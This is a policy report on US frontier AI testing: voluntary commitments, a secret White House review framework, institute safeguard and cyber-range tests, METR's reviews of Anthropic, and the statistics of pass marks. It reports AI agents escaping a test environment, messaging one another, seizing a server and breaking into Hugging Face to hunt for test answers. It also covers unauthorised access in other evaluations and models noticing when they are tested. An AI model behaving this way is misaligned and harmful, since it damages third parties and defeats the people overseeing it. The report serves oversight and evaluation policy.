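- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
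- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

The commitments remain voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the audits to finish. The auditors could also start work a month before the companies have minimum standards to audit against. Those standards will be internal, so the six companies could adopt six different ones. The audits might then show that every company had met its own standard without showing which company's models were safer.

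The three arrangements cover different things, and a company can belong to one without the others.

| | Testing agreements | White House framework | The accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2024 | Order signed 2 June 2026; framework dated 31 July | 29 September 2026 |
| Known participants | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | The government has not named them | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX |
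| Main subject | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Advanced cyber abilities | Whether a company's internal controls work |
| Who does the checking | The centre's staff | Federal agencies; the NSA's director designates covered models | An internal team and an auditor the company hires |
| Who can require a company to take part | Nobody | Nobody, under the order | Nobody |

### How a pre-release test runs

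The model in the earlier example broke into a simulated company network in three of 20 attempts. Under the executive order, its developer could ask the government during development whether the model is covered. Officials would compare it with the classified benchmark, and the NSA's director would decide. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process "against which industry may assess their models", so developers may be able to run some of the comparison themselves. The public does not know whether three break-ins would be enough for the model to be covered.

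**Access.** If the model is covered, the developer can give the government up to 30 days with it. The order calls for protections against leaks, theft and misuse of the developer's intellectual property, but does not specify what the testers get. They might receive only the version that customers will use, or one with its safeguards removed, along with records of the developer's own tests. The second kind of access could reveal more, even in much less time.

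The order directs agencies to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but it does not require the agencies to publish anything or inform Congress. A developer could therefore learn that its model had done badly without its customers, competitors or the states that regulate it finding out.

**Early users.** The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners who will get the model first. According to the government's descriptions of its own records, developers submit confidential customer lists to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, and the government sends back the names of the partners it has cleared.

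The order attaches no consequence to a bad test result. It creates no power to delay a release or require a fix, and there is no public rule about which results should lead to which response. In practice, the government has asked one developer to limit a release and used export controls against another. OpenAI gave the government's request as its reason for limiting GPT-5.6 and did not mention a test result.

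A developer preparing a release therefore can't look up what score would lead to restrictions, how long a limited release would last or how to appeal, even if it knows its own model's score. OpenAI waited twelve days, and Anthropic's models were unavailable for almost three weeks.

### What the government has not published

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains why the group sued. It wants rigorous testing of frontier models, but objects that the administration has not explained how it will decide which models to approve.

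The two sides reached an agreement later that month. The government nonetheless declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. In a letter of 30 October, it said it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which lists:

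- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July
- a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority
- 28 records, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government mainly justifies its secrecy by saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is a plausible reason to hide the details of a cyber benchmark, because an adversary could learn from them what American agencies consider dangerous, and a developer could train a model to do well on the tasks. It is a weaker reason to hide how long a review takes, what access developers give, or whether a company can challenge a decision. The government also cites companies' commercial confidentiality and its own legal advice, which might justify withholding some of that information.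 Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds in the documents it reviewed.

The public does not know what the framework requires, which companies participate, which models it covers or what the threshold for coverage is. Conner adds that outsiders cannot tell whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could limit testing by the UK's AI Security Institute.

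The 28 records in the index run from 25 June to 17 September. The earliest is from the day before OpenAI's limited release and five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government was choosing early users before it had finished the rules for doing so. It continued for at least two and a half months.

### Is the system voluntary?

The administration holds that voluntary evaluation can support a federal testing standard. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The fact sheet presents the framework as a partnership with industry, contrasts it with what it calls the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach", and says the administration is not "picking winners and losers". On the day of the accord, Trump promised that he would "never stifle" AI's growth.

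Conner, who works at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". In the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps add up to one, because the government now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat a government request as an instruction.

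People with quite different politics agree with him. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the generally pro-innovation Foundation for American Innovation, calls the testing programme "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", which its writer had predicted when Trump signed the order. The James Madison Institute warns that an executive branch that controls a company's access to revenue can extract concessions, including on what its models may output. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

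According to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and the courts would quickly have blocked one. But the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models using export controls, a power it already had, rather than the June order. The order's disclaimer does not limit that power. A developer can therefore decline the framework without breaking any rule and still lose access to its market soon afterward.

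The critics' evidence is limited, consisting mainly of two cases from before the framework existed. One involved Anthropic, which was already in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department has been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The withdrawal might therefore reflect that dispute more than how the government treats developers in general. Conner himself allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. No developer is known to have refused the government's request and released a covered model anyway, which would be the best test of whether participation is voluntary.

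Still, "voluntary" seems a poor word for testing when a developer's model worries the government. The word better fits developers whose models are well below the frontier, since they probably never hear from the NSA. It also fits the accord, which has no known penalty for leaving.

The term "licence" also slightly overstates the protections that the system gives developers. A company that applies for a licence usually knows the criteria, gets a decision by a deadline and can appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic faced a restriction like one a licensing authority would impose, but with no published protections of this kind. The order states that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer that thought a rival had received better treatment could not sue on the basis of the order.

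Some critics instead want the order to go further. Three days after it was issued, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that it contained the basic structure of a workable regime and failed only by not making it mandatory. The MONITOR Act would do something similar through a licensing system that, according to Hashim and colleagues, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Supporters and opponents of federal power over AI thus both have reason to want a statute, which could give the government a clear power to stop a release and give companies a way to contest the use of that power.

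### The centre's money and independence

The centre would need to do much of the technical work under most of these plans, but it is small. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. A company that only just reached the FRONTIER Act's top tier would spend $10 million on AI in a little over a day. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so the centre does not need to match the companies' budgets, but it must hire from the same small pool of experts.

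The House bill to write the centre into law would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also proposed removing a cap on how many critical technical experts the centre could hire. He withdrew both, saying it was not yet possible to know how much the centre needed. Even the larger figure would only have been a ceiling, because Congress would still have to appropriate the funds each year.

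The centre's leadership has been unstable too. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News on 8 November. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its research on AI systems, and members of Congress began asking why in August. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

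Control over the centre has been moving to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that three senior officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre.

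A White House official explained the move by saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to government decisions about AI. Some outsiders also think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and money. A test has little value if the officials who could act on the results hear about them too late, and the confusion in June suggests that coordination was a real problem.

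Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. The arrangement concentrates a lot of power in Cairncross's office, which receives the companies' customer lists and is withholding the framework. He would also supervise some of the people who test the models. None of this is evidence that anyone has changed a result. But when the centre published its work, outside researchers could check its methods and notice if a conclusion looked too favourable, and they can't do that with unpublished results.

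## What have voluntary evaluations found, and what changed as a result?

Voluntary evaluations have found serious flaws in AI models and their safeguards, and developers have fixed some of them within days. Showing that a fix prevented harm is much harder, because that depends on whether an attacker would have found and used the flaw first. Some tests have caused harm. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems.

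### Safeguard tests by the American and British institutes

The clearest fixes came from work that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of it that September.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software for its user, and found two new security flaws. OpenAI's existing protections seemed to make the flaws harmless, but when CAISI combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

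AISI focused on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions with some protections removed, and internal policy documents. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its safeguards in response. Anthropic let both institutes attack its classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content. One attack worked across so many kinds of request that Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of patching it.

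The public learned about these flaws mainly from the companies, in general terms and after the repairs. That is reasonable for a weakness in a bioweapon filter, but it means outsiders cannot count the flaws the companies left open or know whether anyone else had found the same ones.

Testing how well a filter resists attack also doesn't show whether it is switched on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. So the institutes were helping to strengthen a filter that was missing from one route to the model. An audit of where the filter ran could have caught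 this.

### The UK's hardest cyber test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated company network that testers build for a model to attack). AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months on it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, it had no deliberate weak path for models to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

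OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which the institute tested from 10 to 13 November. The table gives the results reported by Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
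| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These results are for models with their cyber safeguards off, so they don't show what an ordinary customer could do. No defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A well-staffed company might have noticed an attack that took 15 hours. But the models worked without human help, and they built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

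This finding concerned the model's capability, so OpenAI had no single flaw to fix. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, it had already rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its own safety framework. AISI's results supported that rating, but the public did not see them until about two weeks after the launch. The results may have been more useful to potential victims than to OpenAI. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

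The test was also valuable because easier ones had shown little difference between the models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on the firm's network attack simulations and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Someone who read only Irregular's assessment could have come away less worried than someone who read AISI's.

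Zero Energy may not be useful for long, because once a model succeeds in all 12 runs, the test can measure a successor's improvement only by speed and cost. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has mostly reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk, instead of trying to break its safeguards. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend.

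Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked that conclusion for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

They agreed that the risk had probably been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is worrying because capabilities are the part of the argument most likely to change with the next model.

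Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have known this without METR.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so Anthropic wants outsiders to see it and report reasoned conclusions. The accord with President Trump, which calls for external auditors, was one of the commitments behind the change.

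METR had deeper access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between August and late October METR saw internal training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. METR did not request or receive access to use the unreleased models. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

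Anthropic's public report put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of two. The private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. That is barely below two, but the public wording sounded more certain than the private wording on a question that affects how closely anyone should watch the company. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

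METR could publish those conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic was concerned, plausibly, that the details could help other developers go faster. METR did have the right to tell readers where its findings depended on redacted material. But deeper access had made those findings better informed and also harder for anyone else to check. Brinsa reports METR's view that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

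The reviews have changed what Anthropic writes. When METR found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, Anthropic prepared changes, and METR (2026) updated its review to cover them. METR's review of a report on sabotage risk in March had a similar result. Better arguments are useful, but a company can improve its argument that a model is safe without changing the model or how staff use it.

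### An industry grade for chatbots

The AILuminate benchmark, launched in December 2024, is closer to a shared standard. It was developed by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that also runs tests of computing speed. AILuminate grades how chatbots respond to 12 kinds of hazardous requests, including those involving violent crime, suicide, weapons and privacy. The official test uses thousands of prompts that MLCommons keeps secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. Other AI models judge the chatbots' answers.

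A chatbot's grade, from "Poor" to "Excellent", depends on how it compares with a reference system built from openly available models. It earns "Very Good", for example, if it gives fewer than half as many violating answers as the reference. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude models scored "Very Good" and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored "Good". Both companies had staff in the group behind the benchmark, as did Google, Meta and Microsoft.

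AILuminate shows that competitors can agree on a method and a grading scale without a law. But its grades are based on how many bad answers a model gives in a test, and the launch results did not show that a better grade meant less harm to users. Showing that would require tracking what people did with the chatbots. The original benchmark also graded only chat answers, not agents' actions, so a model could score well and still be able to take over a company's network.

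### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test problems. They ran code on the company's production systems, took some credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

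The company's technical report on the incident, from which the table is drawn, shows that OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | In training runs, left one another notes on a shared server and found a way onto the internet | An internal team noticed some of the activity |
| 27 June | Probed the research network during a cyber evaluation | Investigated an alert; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
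| 4–7 July | Overloaded the shared server, which they had earlier taken control of | Took the server offline, blocked the known routes and resumed cyber tests |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet by a new route and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 19–21 July | – | Detected suspicious activity, told Hugging Face and then the public |

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

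Several evaluations had come before the break-in. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and rated its cyber capability "High", one level below "Critical". That rating was a warning that the model could do damage, but not that it would leave a test to look for the answers. The other model, which carried out most of the break-in, was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a system of tests before release might never have covered it.

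METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study covered the right setting, but the period it examined ended on 16 March, almost two months before the first signs described in OpenAI's account. A yearly or quarterly check would also have missed those signs unless it happened to fall in the weeks when they appeared.

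In reviewing GPT-5.6, government officials were deciding which customers could safely have the model, but the immediate danger was inside OpenAI. On 8 July, the day the government cleared the broad launch, agents in OpenAI's research environment got onto the internet.

The useful warnings came from monitoring logs, and a test score would not have provided them. OpenAI's staff had the information but treated it mainly as a server security problem. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the importance of the agents' communication with one another. OpenAI also says the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but it had turned off safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

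Other testers had similar problems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations. An outside partner had built the tests, which were connected to the internet by mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found seven months later while assembling records for an outside review by METR. The company's original search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

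AISI also had an incident while testing Claude Mythos 5. The model took unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI had deliberately given it internet access. A dangerous test is still dangerous when public officials run it, so a law that required more cyber evaluations would also need rules for containing them.

OpenAI promised stronger containment, more monitoring and a central process for handling incidents. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra, it was monitoring the full record of what its models did, including their written reasoning, and requiring an alignment test before staff could use a new model. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. These changes were larger than any that resulted from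 the evaluations described above, and they came after other companies had been harmed.

OpenAI also reported that, in its own tests of cyber "jailbreaks", GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't measure how much harm was prevented, since an attacker who is refused can try again or use another company's model.

### Have companies kept their promises to test?

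In July 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including internal and external security testing before release. By the following summer, 16 companies had signed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) used a detailed rubric to score these companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

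A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security could score zero if it published nothing about it. The study is better evidence that the public cannot check the commitments than that companies broke them.

The commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more demanding. Companies promised to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks companies had published, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. These scores measure the quality of the frameworks, not whether companies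 follow them.

In 2026, external testing, one of the White House commitments, became deeper at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to assess how the models behaved in the Hugging Face incident. Both companies have a worse record on security, because they ran cyber tests that their own controls failed to contain.

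The Seoul promise depends on thresholds that the companies set and can revise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among its policy changes. Revising a threshold can be sensible as knowledge improves, and the new one may be stricter. But when METR thinks a company may already have crossed a warning threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has kept its promise, because the company both sets the threshold and judges whether it has crossed it.

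OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra raises the same difficulty. The model reached the top of OpenAI's scale for cyber capability, and the company released it with safeguards. Whether the release honours the Seoul commitment depends on how much risk remains with the safeguards on, which AISI's test on Zero Energy did not measure. Cotra argues that no settled methods exist for judging whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. Until companies make such claims, even a well-resourced auditor would often be checking one set of expert opinions against another.

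## Can AI tests be standardised so that a result means the same everywhere?

Standardised tests would give auditors firmer evidence to check than expert opinion. With shared rules, two laboratories could already report nearly the same score for the same model on some tests. It is harder to agree on what the score shows about danger, because a test may not closely resemble the danger and a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. A law with a pass mark needs agreement on both the score and what it shows about danger.

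### What two laboratories would have to fix

A second laboratory could test the model from the earlier example and get zero or twelve break-ins in 20 attempts, rather than three, without either laboratory making a mistake. The table lists the settings the two laboratories would need to match. Most of them appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from the European Union and nine countries, including the United States.

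| Setting | What both laboratories must match | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and host | The exact version, and whose servers run it | Some hosts run a cut-down version of a model to save computing power |
| Safeguards | On or off, and any attempt to get round them | A refusal can look like inability |
| Tools | Software and internet access | With internet access, a model may find an answer it could not have worked out |
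| Compute and time | The limit on each attempt, and how much reasoning the model may do | A low limit cuts off long tasks |
| Prompts | The wording and layout of the instructions | A layout that suits one model may confuse another |
| Attempts | How many, and how to combine them into a score | More attempts give more chances to succeed |
| Scoring | The marking rules, and the person or program that applies them | A lenient marker raises every score |
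| Secrecy | Who has seen the tasks | A model that trained on the tasks will score too high |

The rule for combining attempts can matter as much as the number of attempts. Three break-ins in 20 attempts score 15% if the results are averaged, but 100% if a model gets full credit for any task it solves at least once. The average is more useful to a customer who wants reliability, while the second score is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

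Prompts are hard to standardise. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, explain that details as small as spacing can change a model's score a lot, because each model learned from text in a particular format. Giving two models identical instructions may therefore put one at a disadvantage. The International Network recommends always scoring answers in the same way, but letting prompts vary when the aim is to find out the most each model can do.

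Tests for dangerous abilities usually have that aim. A standard for them would have to specify how much effort testers put into prompting, rather than the exact wording of the prompts. It could require a minimum number of prompt variations. It could also require testers to adjust their prompts on one set of tasks and report results from another, so that they don't tune the prompts to the final test. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final result.

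Results will still vary somewhat even when every setting matches. A model's answers can differ between runs even at a temperature of zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words. A standard therefore has to define how far apart two results can be before anyone should suspect a mistake.

### How a bigger budget changed the result

One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model that AISI tested could complete it until the institute allowed at least 30 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A laboratory with a limit of 10 million tokens would have reported, accurately, that no model could take over the network, while a laboratory with a high enough limit would have reported that at least one of the same models could.

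Token budgets affect results on other tests too. Models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, and some tasks needed 50 million. On software engineering tasks, success rates rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

There may be no computing budget at which test results level off. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, one corporate and one industrial. Each time the researchers multiplied the computing budget by a given factor, performance rose by a similar amount, and they saw no plateau.

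For another set of cyber tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare results over time. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that, according to AISI, models without the limit would succeed too often for it to calculate the length of task they can handle. The limit also makes the models look weaker than they are.

A legal standard could require one result at a fixed budget, for comparison, and another at the budget available to a serious attacker. The second result would need regular updating.

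### How many runs does a pass mark need?

Chance can also give two laboratories different answers. A model's true success rate, *p*, is the share of attempts that would succeed if a laboratory could repeat the test forever. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that breaks in once every 20 attempts on average therefore has about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of never breaking in during 60 runs.

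At 95% confidence, a tester can rule out only those success rates that would produce no successes less than 5% of the time. If 60 runs produce no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. With 300 runs, it could be as high as about 1%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. The last column of the table shows what the remaining uncertainty could mean if an attacker can make 100 independent attempts.

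| Runs with no success | Highest true rate still possible at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Almost 100% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

A perfect score on a dangerous task has the same kind of uncertainty. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. A 78% rate would also be alarming, so the uncertainty hardly affects a judgement about danger. Small samples are a bigger problem when the true rate is close to the legal limit.

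One of the invented clauses near the start would fail a model that took over a network in more than one of 20 attempts. A model with a true rate of 10%, twice what the clause seems to allow, would pass that test 39% of the time. Two laboratories that each ran the test perfectly would disagree 48% of the time about whether this model passed. A developer that could choose between laboratories, or repeat the test, could easily obtain a pass.

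**Burden of proof.** A better clause would set a limit on the true break-in rate and say whether the regulator or the developer has the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is 5% and testers break in 3 times in 20 attempts. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%, so 20 attempts are too few to show whether the model is above or below the limit. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer can release the model if the regulator has to prove that it exceeds the limit, but not if the developer has to prove that it is below the limit.

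More runs would help careful developers as well as the public. A developer could show that its model was below the 5% limit with 60 runs and no break-ins. But a model with a true rate of 1% would fail that test 45% of the time, because it would break in at least once. With 300 runs, the law could allow up to eight break-ins and there would still be 95% confidence that the true rate was below 5%. The 1% model would then fail less than 1% of the time.

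The extra runs would be cheap for a company that spends $1 billion on AI. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run on AISI's hardest network, 300 runs would cost about $50,000. Adding observations to an uplift study would be more expensive, because each one needs another human participant.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and representative. Three hundred attacks on one simulated network give a precise estimate for that network, but a model might do much better or worse on others. In AI 800-3, published in February 2026, NIST separates a model's accuracy on a particular set of questions from its "generalized accuracy" on the wider range of questions that the set represents. NIST used 22 AI models and three benchmarks to show how a statistical model can estimate generalized accuracy and its uncertainty, and identify which questions are hard.

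Laboratories therefore need many networks as well as many runs for cyber tests. The networks are more expensive, since a hard one can take months to build. Public money would probably do more good if spent on networks than on runs, because several laboratories could share the networks.

### Does the score measure the danger in the law?

A test can give the same result everywhere and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers call a test valid if it measures what they claim it measures. The FRONTIER Act is aimed at catastrophic incidents, and a multiple-choice biology exam could produce identical scores in every laboratory without showing whether a model would help an amateur make a weapon. Whether it would also depends on practical skill, access to materials and whether the model's safeguards work.

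The International Network asks testers to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, and to explain how the tasks relate to it. When the connection is indirect, the Network asks them to support the explanation with expert judgement and a description of how the harm would occur. A statute could require developers to publish this explanation alongside the score, so that readers could dispute the explanation even if they accepted the score.

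AISI's hardest cyber test shows how much such an argument has to cover. With their safeguards off, the models took over an undefended network. To estimate the risk of an attack on a power company from that result, someone has to estimate how often defenders would notice, how well the safeguards would hold and how much damage the intruder could do. The test could overstate the danger from an ordinary customer and understate the danger from an attacker with a larger budget or a stolen copy of the model.

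A law that relied on automated tests might also give more weight to dangers that computers can score easily. A program can check whether a model took over a computer network, but it can less easily judge whether a model would resist human control. The Network warns that automating tests can push testers towards whatever a machine can mark, and recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a sample of answers.

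### When models outgrow the test

A test stops distinguishing between models once they all do well on it, which researchers call saturation. AISI's limited-budget cyber tasks had reached that point by the time AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI found that both models succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks. The longest would take a person 12 hours, so the tasks could not show how these models would do on harder ones.

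El Filali and Bedar cite a rule of thumb from Ofir Press, who created a widely used programming benchmark. If the best model scores 80% when a benchmark is launched, the benchmark is already "dead". Press suggests aiming for a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. This is good advice for researchers, who want to measure progress, but a regulator may need to know whether today's models have passed a particular threshold, even if most of them have.

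If a statute names a test that has become saturated, the effect depends on what the test measures. If it measures a dangerous ability, every new frontier model will eventually have that ability. A rule barring release on that basis would bar them all, and regulators would be under heavy pressure to grant exemptions. If the test measures good behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, every model will eventually pass, and developers can keep citing the result when it is no longer very informative.

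Congress could avoid this by naming the danger in the statute and requiring an agency to choose the tests, review them on a schedule and replace them when they saturate. The old tests would still be useful for screening. A model that cannot break into an easy network doesn't need months of testing on a hard one, so screening would spare smaller developers some expense.

Keeping the tasks secret, as MLCommons does with AILuminate, slows saturation. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST started a programme called AITE in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to repeat a test or find errors in it. A regulator could publish the method and some sample tasks, and give the full set only to accredited laboratories,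 which could then at least check one another.

### Models that suspect a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. That is doubtful because models can recognise that they may be under test, which is called evaluation awareness. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

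The model considered the possibility in 96% of runs. This figure doesn't show that the model reached a conclusion or behaved differently as a result. It also comes from a single test, and a model might consider the possibility less often in ordinary use or in a more realistic test.

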